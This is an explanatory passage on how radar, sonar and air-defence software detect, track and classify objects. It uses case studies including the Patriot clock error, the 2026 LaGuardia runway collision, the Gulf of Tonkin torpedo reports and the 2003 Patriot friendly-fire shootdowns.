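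The Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the software used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate a "range gate", the area where the missile should appear next. If the radar found an object there, the software confirmed it as a Scud and from then on processed only the part of the beam inside the gate. A small error in time could therefore misplace the gate and make the system ignore a missile its radar could detect.

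The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software cut off the remaining digits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by about one part in a million:

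error per tenth of a second = 0.1 ÷ 2^20 ≈ 0.000000095 s

tenths of a second in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

total error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 s

The battery had been running for about 100 hours when the Scud arrived. GAO calculated how far the gate would have shifted after different running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
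|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to GAO, the target would leave the gate after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the error was five times as large. The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 m per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives elsewhere in its report. At the slower speed, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 m, and the missile would still have been well outside the gate.

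In July 1992, Skeel pointed out a puzzle in GAO's explanation. To predict a missile's movement, the software needs only the time between two radar pulses. If the same slightly slow clock times both pulses, nearly all the error cancels when the software subtracts one time from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would move the gate by about 2 mm.

Skeel learned from informants he doesn't name that programmers had modified the old software to handle fast ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate way to convert the clock's count into seconds. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error of 0.34 seconds remained. This made the elapsed time too long, so the gate would have been ahead of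 the missile. Although Skeel's informants are unnamed, his account explains why the error did not cancel, and it gives the same figure as GAO, whose staff had examined the program.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, enough for the system to lose a Scud, but GAO found that Army officials did not calculate this from the data. They assumed that crews were not running the system for that long, because its designers had intended it to stay in one place for only a few hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

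Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew could have done this every few hours if someone had told them how long the system could run before it needed a restart, but they could not have worked that out from a single track on the screen. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and they found the fault that way.

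A correctly placed gate would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The runway collision at LaGuardia

At 11.37 p.m. on 22 March 2026, a regional jet operating as an Air Canada flight landed at New York's LaGuardia Airport and hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), released in April, the airport's surface surveillance system gave controllers no warning.

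ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X) combines a radar that scans the ground with signals from transponders, radio units that identify the vehicle or aircraft carrying them. It uses these data to produce a map of the airport for the control tower and sounds an alarm when it predicts a collision.

A transponder makes data association much easier because its signal includes an identity, so the software doesn't have to match detections to tracks by position alone. None of the seven emergency vehicles on the taxiway that night had a transponder. They were on their way to help another aircraft and gathered close together before crossing the runway. Their radar targets repeatedly merged and separated, so ASDE-X could not establish what NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called a "track of high confidence", as AVweb reported. At the time of the accident, the tower's display showed only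 two targets for the seven vehicles. The software had no reliable track of the truck to compare with the jet's, so it predicted no conflict.

Two controllers were in the tower. One was coordinating the emergency, so the other was issuing instructions to traffic both on the runways and on the taxiways. The NTSB timeline shows that he had cleared the jet to land about two minutes before he cleared the trucks to cross. The last 33 seconds went as follows:

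| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:36:51 | Red runway entrance lights come on at the taxiway. The lead truck is stationary, about 140 m from the runway. |
| 11:37:04 | The controller clears the trucks to cross. The jet is about 40 m above the ground and 1.3 km from the taxiway. |
| 11:37:07 | The lead truck's crew reads back the clearance and starts moving. |
| 11:37:12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells the truck to stop. |
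| 11:37:17 | The jet's main wheels touch down. |
| 11:37:20 | The controller tells the truck to stop again. |
| 11:37:21 | The entrance lights go out. |
| 11:37:24 | The jet hits the truck. |

The controller could tell the trucks were there without ASDE-X. He had spoken to the crew, who asked permission for "Truck 1 and company" to cross, and visibility was good apart from light rain. The tracking failure deprived him of an alarm that might have alerted him to his mistake.

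The red lights worked, even though ASDE-X also controls them. They warn anyone approaching a runway that an aircraft is landing or taking off, so the software needed only the jet's track to turn them on. It needed the truck's track as well to sound the alarm. The lights were on when the controller cleared the truck and stayed on until it had almost reached the runway. They then went out, as designed, two or three seconds before the jet arrived.

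The truck's crew therefore received contradictory instructions from the controller and the lights. A crew member told investigators he heard someone say "stop stop stop" but did not know at first who it was for. The truck also had a tablet that showed nearby aircraft and vehicles but could not warn of a collision.

ASDE-X has prevented accidents elsewhere. WTOP's *What to know about the safety system that failed to prevent* describes two near-collisions in 2023 that the NTSB investigated. In San Diego, the alarm alerted controllers when a private jet was approaching a runway occupied by a Southwest Airlines plane. They came within about 30 m of each other. In Boston, investigators credited the system with keeping a JetBlue plane from hitting another aircraft crossing the runway. Both cases involved two aircraft rather than a group of ground vehicles. Airliners and business jets normally carry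 transponders, so the software probably had two clear tracks to compare.

An alarm at LaGuardia might not have come much earlier than the controller's warning. Rick Castaldo, a retired engineer who helped design ASDE-X for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told WTOP that the software can't predict what a stationary vehicle will do. The truck started moving about 17 seconds before the collision, and the controller first told its driver to stop about nine seconds before, so an alarm triggered by the truck's movement could have come at most about eight seconds earlier. Even a few seconds could have mattered, because the truck was still well short of the runway and moving slowly when the controller called.

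Castaldo also recalled that officials worried about nuisance alarms when the system was new. He thought they cut back the alerts so far that controllers get them "just in time to look up and see the accident". This is one engineer's opinion, and the San Diego and Boston cases show that the warnings can come early enough.

The FAA recommended transponders for emergency vehicles in May 2025, ten months before the accident (The Spokesman-Review, *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*). CBS News asked all 35 airports with ASDE-X about transponders, and 26 said they already used at least some (*LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*). LaGuardia's operator now plans to install them at its three main airports, and the FAA will equip 1,900 vehicles at 44 airports (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA says it will install transponders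 on 1,900 airport vehicles*). With transponders, the software could have tracked each truck separately, but the NTSB has not said whether this would have prevented the collision.

The NTSB has not determined the cause either. In August, the FAA moved to dismiss two other controllers who had allegedly left work about an hour early that night, but the NTSB has not established whether their absence contributed (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*). The investigation was still open in October, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*.

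## How underwater sound becomes a sonar contact

Sonar software also turns a received signal into detections and tracks, but passive sonar has no echo to analyze. Its hydrophones pick up a continuous mixture of sound from ships, waves, animals and the listening vessel's own machinery. The software separates the sound by direction, then searches for tones and rhythms in each direction. Once the software or an operator attributes some of the sound to an object, the crew has a contact, even if no one knows what the object is.

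### Finding the direction of a sound

The simplest form of beamforming is called delay-and-sum. Suppose an array has its hydrophones in a straight row, 0.75 m apart, and the sound of a distant ship arrives 30 degrees off broadside, the direction at right angles to the row. The sound has to travel a little further to reach each successive hydrophone:

extra distance = 0.75 m × sin 30° = 0.375 m

delay = 0.375 m ÷ 1,500 m per second = 0.25 ms

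To listen in that direction, the software delays the signals from the hydrophones that the sound reached first so that all the signals line up, then adds them. With 32 hydrophones, it delays the first signal by 7.75 ms. As in matched filtering, the wanted signal adds up while noise that varies randomly from one hydrophone to the next mostly cancels, so the ship stands out 32 times as strongly as it would on one hydrophone. The software repeats the sum on the same stretch of sound with different delays for other directions, and takes the loudest directions as bearings.

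This array is about 24 m long. Its beam is roughly 3 degrees wide for a tone of 1,000 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). At 100 Hz the beam is more than 30 degrees wide, so the software can barely separate two ships. Much machinery noise is at low frequencies, so warships and submarines tow very long arrays.

At high frequencies, the array can confuse one direction with another. One cycle of a 2,000 Hz tone lasts 0.5 ms. If the tone comes from 30 degrees on the other side of broadside, it reaches each successive hydrophone 0.25 ms early instead of 0.25 ms late. The difference is exactly one cycle, so both directions produce the same sum.

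A straight array also can't distinguish a ship to port from one at the same angle to starboard at any frequency, because the delays depend only on the angle between the sound and the line of hydrophones. The crew can find out which side the ship is on by turning. Once the array has straightened out on the new heading, the true bearing will have hardly changed, while the false one will have moved by twice the angle of the turn.

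### Tones and propeller rhythm

Pumps, generators and gears vibrate at steady rates and send tones through the hull into the water. To find these tones, the software takes a few seconds of sound from one beam and calculates how much power it contains at each frequency. Ten seconds of sound is enough to separate tones 0.1 Hz apart. A band 0.1 Hz wide contains only a thousandth of the noise in a band 100 Hz wide, so a tone that nobody could hear through headphones may still stand out. Noise from the sea limits how faint a tone the software can detect. DOSITS's *What are common underwater sounds?*, a page on an educational website about ocean acoustics, reproduces a chart of typical background noise in bands 1 Hz wide, based on measurements that Wenz published in 1962.

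The operator sees the result as a frequency-time display. Each new calculation adds a row in which brightness shows the power at each frequency, and older rows move down the screen. A steady tone appears as a vertical line against the speckled background of random noise, and the operator can often see the line even when the tone is too faint to notice in any single row. If a ship with a 60 Hz generator approaches at 5 m per second, the Doppler shift raises the tone by 0.2 Hz. When the ship turns away, the tone drops and the line moves left.

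When a propeller turns fast enough, its blades create bubbles, which collapse with a hiss spread over a wide range of frequencies. The hiss gets louder and softer as each blade passes through the uneven flow behind the hull. With a four-bladed propeller turning 150 times a minute, the loudness rises and falls ten times a second. Only the loudness varies at 10 Hz, and the hiss contains no tone at that frequency, so the ordinary frequency-time display may show nothing there.

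To recover the rhythm, the software keeps only a high band of the noise, squares every sample and smooths the result. Squaring makes all the values positive, so their average follows the loudness. If the loudness varies by a fraction m at a rate f, then:

signal = (1 + m cos 2πft) × noise

smoothed square = noise power × (1 + 2m cos 2πft + m² cos² 2πft)

The middle term is a tone at the blade rate, 10 Hz in this example, which the software can find in the usual way. If one blade differs slightly from the others, a weaker line appears at the shaft rate of 2.5 Hz, and dividing 10 by 2.5 gives four blades. Without that second line, this propeller would look the same as a five-bladed one at 120 turns a minute, which also has a blade rate of 10 Hz.

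A trained listener can sometimes hear this rhythm directly. But both the listener and the calculation detect only noise that rises and falls regularly, and things in the sea other than propellers can produce that too.

### How the sea distorts the sound

Sound travels faster in warm water than in cold, and it bends toward water where it travels more slowly. Suppose sound starts out horizontally near a warm surface, where its speed is 1,520 m per second. When it reaches deeper water where its speed is 1,500 m per second, it is heading downward at about 9 degrees and sinking about 160 m per kilometre. A listener near the surface may miss a ship that a submarine further down can hear clearly. How far an operator can rely on an empty display therefore depends on the water temperature that day.

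Sound also reflects from the surface and the seabed, so sound from the same ship can reach an array by several paths. The arrivals can reinforce or cancel one another, which makes a steady tone fade in and out. A reflection can also give a false bearing. If sound from the ship in the earlier example reaches a level array by a path that rises from the seabed at 30 degrees, the delay between hydrophones shrinks to about 0.22 ms, and software that calculates the bearing as if the path were level places the ship 26 degrees off broadside instead of 30. For a ship directly in line with the array, a reflection arriving at the same upward angle causes an error of 30 degrees.

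Animals also add sounds. Snapping shrimp crackle over a wide range of frequencies, and whales make calls that can appear on the display as lines. Fish are a problem for active sonar because their gas-filled swim bladders reflect sound well, so a dense shoal can return a strong echo.

### Why bearings alone do not give a range

Suppose a submarine's crew hears a ship due north and tracks it for ten minutes. If the ship is 5 km away and moving east at 5 m per second relative to the submarine, it will end up 3 km east and 5 km north, at a bearing of 31 degrees. A ship 10 km away with twice the relative velocity will end up 6 km east and 10 km north, also at 31 degrees. The two bearings also match at every moment in between, because doubling all the distances leaves the angles unchanged. While the submarine and the ship hold steady courses, the crew therefore cannot tell the two cases apart from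 bearings alone, however long they listen or however much computing they use.

The crew can tell the near ship from the far ship by manoeuvring. Suppose that after ten minutes the submarine adds 5 m per second to its eastward velocity. The near ship then stays in the same place relative to the submarine, but the far ship continues to draw ahead.

| Time | Bearing if the ship started 5 km away | Bearing if the ship started 10 km away |
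|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0° |
| 10 minutes | 31° | 31° |
| 20 minutes, submarine on a steady course | 50° | 50° |
| 20 minutes, submarine having manoeuvred at 10 minutes | 31° | 42° |

This works only if the ship holds its course in the meantime. If it also turns, the software may calculate a range that looks precise but is wrong. An operator with headphones can't reliably judge distance by loudness either, because a noisy ship far away can sound like a quiet one nearby.

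In 2013 the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported that the AN/BYG-1, the system American submarine crews use to track targets and aim torpedoes, had not met the navy's requirement for locating targets. A trained crew could still often get a torpedo close enough for it to find the target on its own. The navy couldn't test its new software for estimating range from one of its towed arrays, or a new display to help with ambiguous bearings, because the array broke down.

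The same office judged that the submarines' sonar did not adequately help operators track contacts in areas with many ships, and suggested automation to pick out contacts that posed an immediate danger. In 2015 DOT&E saw improvement on submarines with one type of array but did not change its overall verdict. It also questioned the navy's main measure of performance in hunting submarines, the time between detection by the system and detection by the operator. That time can be short even if the system detected the submarine too late.

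### The carriers' Torpedo Warning System

A torpedo travelling at 20 m per second covers 6 km in five minutes, which leaves little time for manoeuvres and repeated bearings. The American navy had been working for over ten years on a way to destroy incoming torpedoes, and it sped up the work after the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010. It decided to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships first. The carrier would tow an array of hydrophones, and software would combine the sound with the ship's radar data to form tracks and raise alerts. An operator could then launch a small interceptor, the Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo.

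The navy put a prototype of the Torpedo Warning System on the carrier *George H. W. Bush* in March 2013. In May, a barge fired exercise torpedoes at the ship, giving the system ten chances to raise an alert. In November, the navy ran six more trials and added civilian acoustics specialists, who watched the displays and warned the crew themselves. DOT&E concluded that the specialists improved detection, but could not say whether they would also reduce false alerts, because the test area contained few things that could cause them. It recommended testing the system again once the navy had updated the alert software and a crew member had taken over the specialist's job.

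*Bush* took the system on deployment in 2014. According to DOT&E, the deployment helped to identify what caused false alerts, but the navy still needed to test the system against torpedoes with those causes present. A torpedo's propeller is easier to recognise in quiet water than in a busy shipping lane, so separate tests can't show whether the software can detect a torpedo among the propellers of other ships.

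By 2015, after two rounds of tests with the specialists on board, DOT&E had concluded that most of the system's ability to detect torpedoes and raise alerts came from the specialists rather than the automatic functions. The following year, DOT&E explained that a trained operator could raise an alert by hand when the automatic one came late or not at all, and was also needed to judge whether an alert was real.

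These results are good evidence that the specialists could find torpedoes on the displays before the software raised an alert, but weaker evidence of how an ordinary crew would do at sea. The tests were tightly scripted for safety, so the operators could concentrate on torpedoes. The water was mostly quiet, and DOT&E suspected that the test torpedoes were louder than most real ones in some conditions. The deployments did not provide the missing evidence, because crews on *Theodore Roosevelt* and *Harry S. Truman* rarely put the array in the water. As a result, the developers also got little data for improving the software or training it to reject false alerts.

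The last tests took place in October 2017 off British Columbia. The system alerted on incoming torpedoes and produced no false alerts. But DOT&E pointed out that the range and the waters around it were largely clear of other ships, so the tests provided little evidence of how the system would perform in a congested shipping lane. There was also little data on how well operators could reject false alerts.

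Even for empty water, a short test with no false alerts is limited evidence that they are rare. The active part of the sonar ran for just over 45 hours. Suppose the whole system was operating throughout, and that false alerts came at random once every 15 hours on average. The chance of having none in 45 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The test therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, which is about 11 false alerts a week. On a carrier, each false alert could lead to a violent turn or an interceptor launch, and a crew that had been through several might hesitate at a real alert.

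The navy cut the programme's funding and then, in September 2018, suspended development. DOT&E's last report on the programme, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*, says that operators supported by contractors gave successful alerts in "simple and structured scenarios", but that the effect of false alerts was "unknown". After five years of tests at sea, there was no public figure for how often the system would give false alerts near other ships. The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers* summarised DOT&E's findings as showing progress, but not fast enough. The navy planned to remove the equipment from its carriers by 2023.

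### False alerts in the fleet's main sonar

The Torpedo Warning System was a small, troubled programme, but the public record has a similar gap for the AN/SQQ-89, the undersea combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. The navy's plans covered 144 of these systems by 1999, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Surface Ship ASW Combat System (AN/SQQ-89)*. Recent versions use active and passive sonar to find submarines, and passive sonar to warn of torpedoes.

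In its reports for 2014 through 2017, DOT&E wrote that the navy intended to "reduce false alerts" but did not give a rate. The reports for 2018 and 2020 do not mention false alerts. The full assessments are classified, so the navy may well know the rate even though the public does not.

In 2017, DOT&E's *AN/SQQ-89A(V)15 Integrated Undersea Warfare (USW) Combat System Suite* still found that the version then under test fell short of the navy's standard for detecting torpedoes, even though the torpedoes were American exercise models. A year later, DOT&E judged that the same version had met the standard against a limited set of torpedoes. The navy had nothing that could adequately imitate foreign torpedoes, and no stand-in for the small coastal submarines that DOT&E considered a common threat. Operators therefore had no test results to show how far they could trust the system against either.

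Some false alerts come from real objects other than the ones the crew is looking for. During a 2012 exercise with a different sonar, which transmits low-frequency sound over long distances, the fleet did not show that it could match the sonar's non-submarine detections to the known positions of surface ships. DOT&E warned that if the fleet could not exclude those ships, its few submarine-hunting units could not follow up the contacts that mattered. Other sensors could locate the ships, so the fleet had a way to check these detections but did not manage to use it.

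### The torpedo reports of 4 August 1964

The specialists on the carriers did well by looking at evidence that the automatic alerts had not yet acted on, but having the signal itself does not ensure that an operator will catch the machine's mistakes. Sonar crews had the signal long before they had alert software, and one of the most consequential false alarms in naval history came from men listening to it.

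On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats that attack as beyond doubt. Two nights later, *Maddox* and a second destroyer, *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. The night was very dark, with thunderstorms in the area, and American intelligence had warned the ships that an attack might be imminent.

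*Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (Hanyok, 2001), a history written for the National Security Agency, reconstructs how the first torpedo report arose. At 9.34 p.m. a radar contact appeared about 9 km from *Maddox*, closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later, at about 5.7 km, it seemed to turn sharply away. The men in the ship's combat information centre took this for the turn a boat makes after firing a torpedo, although North Vietnamese doctrine was to fire from less than 1 km. According to Hanyok, the sonar operator noticed a spike of noise but did not call it a torpedo, and the men in the centre reached that conclusion themselves. Ogier, the ship's captain, gave a different account three weeks after the event in *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 August 1964* (1964). He wrote that sonar reported the sound and that someone classified it as a torpedo, but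 he did not say who.

Both ships then turned hard at about 30 knots to avoid it. The turns made more noise, including the sound of *Maddox*'s own propellers reflecting off its rudders. The sonar crew reported this noise as more torpedoes, and the ship turned again to evade them. By the end of the night *Maddox* had dodged at least 26 suspected torpedoes.

Ogier's report makes it fairly clear why nobody broke the cycle. The sonar crew had trained at 15 to 20 knots and did not know what their own ship sounded like at 30 knots on rapidly changing courses. During the action, the officers did not think it appropriate to question the sonar reports. That was reasonable at the time, since ignoring a real torpedo could have sunk the ship, while dodging a false one meant only an unnecessary turn. But each turn also made the noise that led to the next alarm.

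Several independent checks were available. *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected no torpedoes all night. Hanyok counts this against the attack, but it is weak evidence, because Ogier noted that this sonar had missed torpedoes in exercises when crews knew they had passed close by. The pilots overhead provide stronger evidence against an attack. They could see the destroyers' wakes but repeatedly found no boats when the ships directed them to radar contacts. On the other side, four men on *Turner Joy*, who had already been told to expect torpedoes, reported seeing a torpedo wake about 90 m away. Others reported a boat, smoke and a searchlight.

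On reflection, Ogier accepted only the first three torpedo reports as valid, so by the ship's own count at least 23 of the 26 were false. Hanyok rejects the other three as well and concludes that there was no attack that night. But Rear Admiral Lloyd Vasey and members of *Turner Joy*'s crew support a theory, described in Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, that an attack did take place and that the boats may have been Chinese.

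The US government did not wait for the analysis. It also had intercepted messages, which Hanyok argues intelligence staff misread. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and within three days Congress authorised the president to use force in South-East Asia.

### Mink and herring in Swedish waters

The crew of *Maddox* had only minutes to interpret what they heard, and their own ship's noise masked other sounds in the water. Swedish analysts had more time and no such interference, yet they appear to have made a similar mistake for years.

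After a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base in 1981, the armed forces began recording underwater sound along the coast. According to Herripedia's *Rigby's Encyclopaedia of the Herring*, the recordings seemed to reveal regular submarine intrusions through the 1980s and early 1990s. In the mid-1990s, a suspicious sound rather like a propeller turned out to be swimming mink. Another sound continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1996 the military called in two biologists, Håkan Westerberg and Magnus Wahlberg, who traced it to herring releasing gas.

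Herripedia is an unofficial website, so its account of the submarine hunt deserves some caution. Some Swedish reports may still have been right, and the submarine of 1981 was certainly real. The biology is better supported. Wahlberg and Westerberg (2003), in *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release*, put herring in a low-pressure chamber, where the gas in their swim bladders expanded and escaped through the anal opening. They also recorded herring in a fish trap and in open water. The escaping gas made what they call a pulsed chirp, a series of 7 to 50 short pulses lasting about a tenth of a second or less, during which the main frequency fell from about 4.1 to 3.0 kHz. A single chirp is faint, but 10,000 fish chirping at once would produce 10,000 times the power, or 40 dB more.

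Wilson, Batty and Dill independently recorded captive herring making longer bursts of rapid ticks, lasting up to 7.6 seconds and mostly at night. Video of Atlantic herring linked these sounds to bubbles leaving the fish.

Listeners try to detect machinery by its regular pulses, and the steady paddling of a mink could pass for a slow propeller. More careful listening might not have exposed either mistake, because the regular sounds were real. The analysts needed recordings of known animals for comparison, and designers of classifiers that learn from examples need them for the same reason. Wahlberg and Westerberg knew of no marine animal other than herring that makes the pulsed chirp, and they suggested that fishermen could use it to find the fish.

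## How software labels a track as friend or enemy

The Swedish analysts heard real sounds and attributed them to the wrong source. Air-defence software can likewise mislabel an aircraft that the radar has detected and tracked correctly. An ordinary echo doesn't show whose aircraft returned it, so the software has to work that out from other evidence. Whether the crew ignores the track, watches it or fires at it depends heavily on the label.

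### What the software has to go on

The most direct evidence comes from IFF (identification friend or foe). A ground unit, ship or aircraft transmits a coded radio signal toward the track. If the aircraft there carries a suitable transponder, it sends back a coded reply. The receiving equipment calculates the aircraft's position from the reply's delay and direction, and the software attaches the reply to the nearest track.

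The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that IFF has five modes, which can work together or alone. All coalition aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003 used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes the reply much harder for an enemy to imitate, but the interrogator and the replying aircraft both need the right key.

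A correct encrypted answer to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. IFF can't positively identify hostile aircraft, and a missing answer is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The transponder may have failed, or the pilot may have switched it off. The aircraft or the system querying it may have the wrong codes. The aircraft's own wing may block the signal during a turn, and a civil aircraft can't answer a military code at all.

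An object's movement also provides evidence. A ballistic missile falls steeply at several times the speed of sound, which no airliner does. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, may descend straight toward the radar, but so may a fighter returning to an air base next to it.

Commanders also set up corridors, which are routes with fixed heights and speeds for friendly aircraft. An aircraft that keeps to a corridor is probably friendly, but the people judging it need to know the current routes to use this clue. An aircraft outside every corridor may be hostile, but it may also be damaged, short of fuel or avoiding a storm.

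Another unit may have followed the aircraft since take-off and can share its track, with the label, over a data link. The receiving software then has to match the shared track to its own track of the same aircraft. If one of the radars is misaligned, the software may attach the "friend" label to a neighbouring track. If the first unit chose the wrong label, every unit that accepts it will repeat the mistake.

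The echo may contain clues to what the aircraft is. Spinning rotor and jet engine blades shift the frequency of small parts of the echo in a regular pattern, much as a ship's propeller varies the loudness of its noise. The radar must watch the aircraft long enough to measure the pattern, and it can usually detect a jet engine's blades only from ahead or behind. The echo's strength is a poor guide to size because it changes as the aircraft turns.

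### From evidence to a label

In a rule-based system, engineers decide in advance what each class of object should look like. For an anti-radiation missile, they might specify a range of speeds, heights and angles of descent, and no reply to IFF. The software compares each track with these conditions and assigns the class that fits. Some systems require a track to meet every condition, while others add up points for each condition met. If no class fits, the track remains unknown. The software repeats the comparison as new detections arrive, so a label can change when an aircraft turns or levels off.

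Engineers face much the same trade-off as with a detection threshold. If they make the ranges wide, the software will recognise unfamiliar types of missile but will also label more friendly aircraft as missiles. With narrow ranges, it may miss a missile that flies in an unexpected way.

Written rules let an engineer find out afterwards exactly which conditions a track met. But if other aircraft far outnumber missiles, an object that meets all the conditions for a missile may still be more likely to be one of those aircraft. Simple rules of this kind ignore how many of each are in the sky.

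### Why most flagged tracks can be harmless

Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile, and that the software flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are harmless:

hostile tracks flagged = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless tracks flagged = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

chance that a flagged track is hostile = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven flagged tracks are therefore harmless, although the software labels 99% of tracks correctly. An operator who knows only the 99% figure could assume that a flagged track is almost certainly hostile. That would be true if half of all tracks were hostile, but the chance that a flagged track is hostile drops quickly as hostile tracks become rarer.

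| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the engineers would have to cut the software's false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless tracks to about 1 in 9,000 for a flagged track to be 90% likely to be hostile.

A flag that is right 9% of the time is still useful because it raises about ninetyfold the chance that a track is hostile, which is a good reason to look more closely. Whether it also justifies firing depends on how much harm a real missile would do and how long the crew can wait.

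The same calculation shows that a missing IFF answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose hostile aircraft never answer correctly, all other aircraft are friendly, and 2% of the friendly ones fail to answer. Out of 1,000 tracks, one hostile aircraft and about 20 friendly ones are silent, so a silent aircraft is hostile about 5% of the time. If 10% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, the figure drops to 1%.

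A second test can help greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If two tests with the 99% and 1% rates both flag a track, the chance that it is hostile rises from 9% with one test to 91%. But signs of hostility often have a shared cause. An electrical fault could silence a friendly aircraft's transponder and radio, and the pilot might then leave the corridor and take the shortest way home. Software that treated these signs as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the chance that the aircraft is hostile.

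### The Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine of them against ballistic missiles. In the other two, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

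No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. An order not to fire at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the software had labelled both as missiles.

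The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio it gave as 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Two of these ended in a shootdown, so the error rate per opportunity was tiny, but 18% of the American engagements hit friendly aircraft. The software may also have mislabelled other aircraft that crews did not fire at.

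The Patriot did better against missiles. The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. It attributed the shootdowns partly to the system being poorly suited to this war. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the crews had learned to trust the software. The board thought a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but in Iraq the missiles came one or a few at a time among thousands of friendly flights.

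### How the Tornado became a missile

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just started to descend and was at about 5,500 m. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. The aircraft did not answer an IFF interrogation. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

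The Royal Air Force inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in May 2004, listed the Patriot's classification rules among eight contributory factors. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. According to the inquiry, the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria could have missed a weapon that intelligence didn't know about, but the broad ones were also dangerous with so many friendly aircraft passing overhead.

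Hawley reports that Patriot tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify tracks. The developers had not fully corrected this in later versions, and the crews' training did not cover it.

The IFF failure was partly in the aircraft and partly at the battery. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. An RAF unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no fault. But investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission. They concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

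The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the crew did not have the codes for Mode 1. The inquiry counted the missing codes as another contributory factor, since Mode 1 might have given a friendly aircraft a second way to identify itself. The codes would have made no difference on this flight, though, if the power failure had disabled the entire transponder. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the software from classifying the Tornado as a missile.

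The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Even the normal equipment might not have been enough. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems in general were far from being able to share tracks reliably or recognise when two sensors were tracking the same object. Even a battery's link to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

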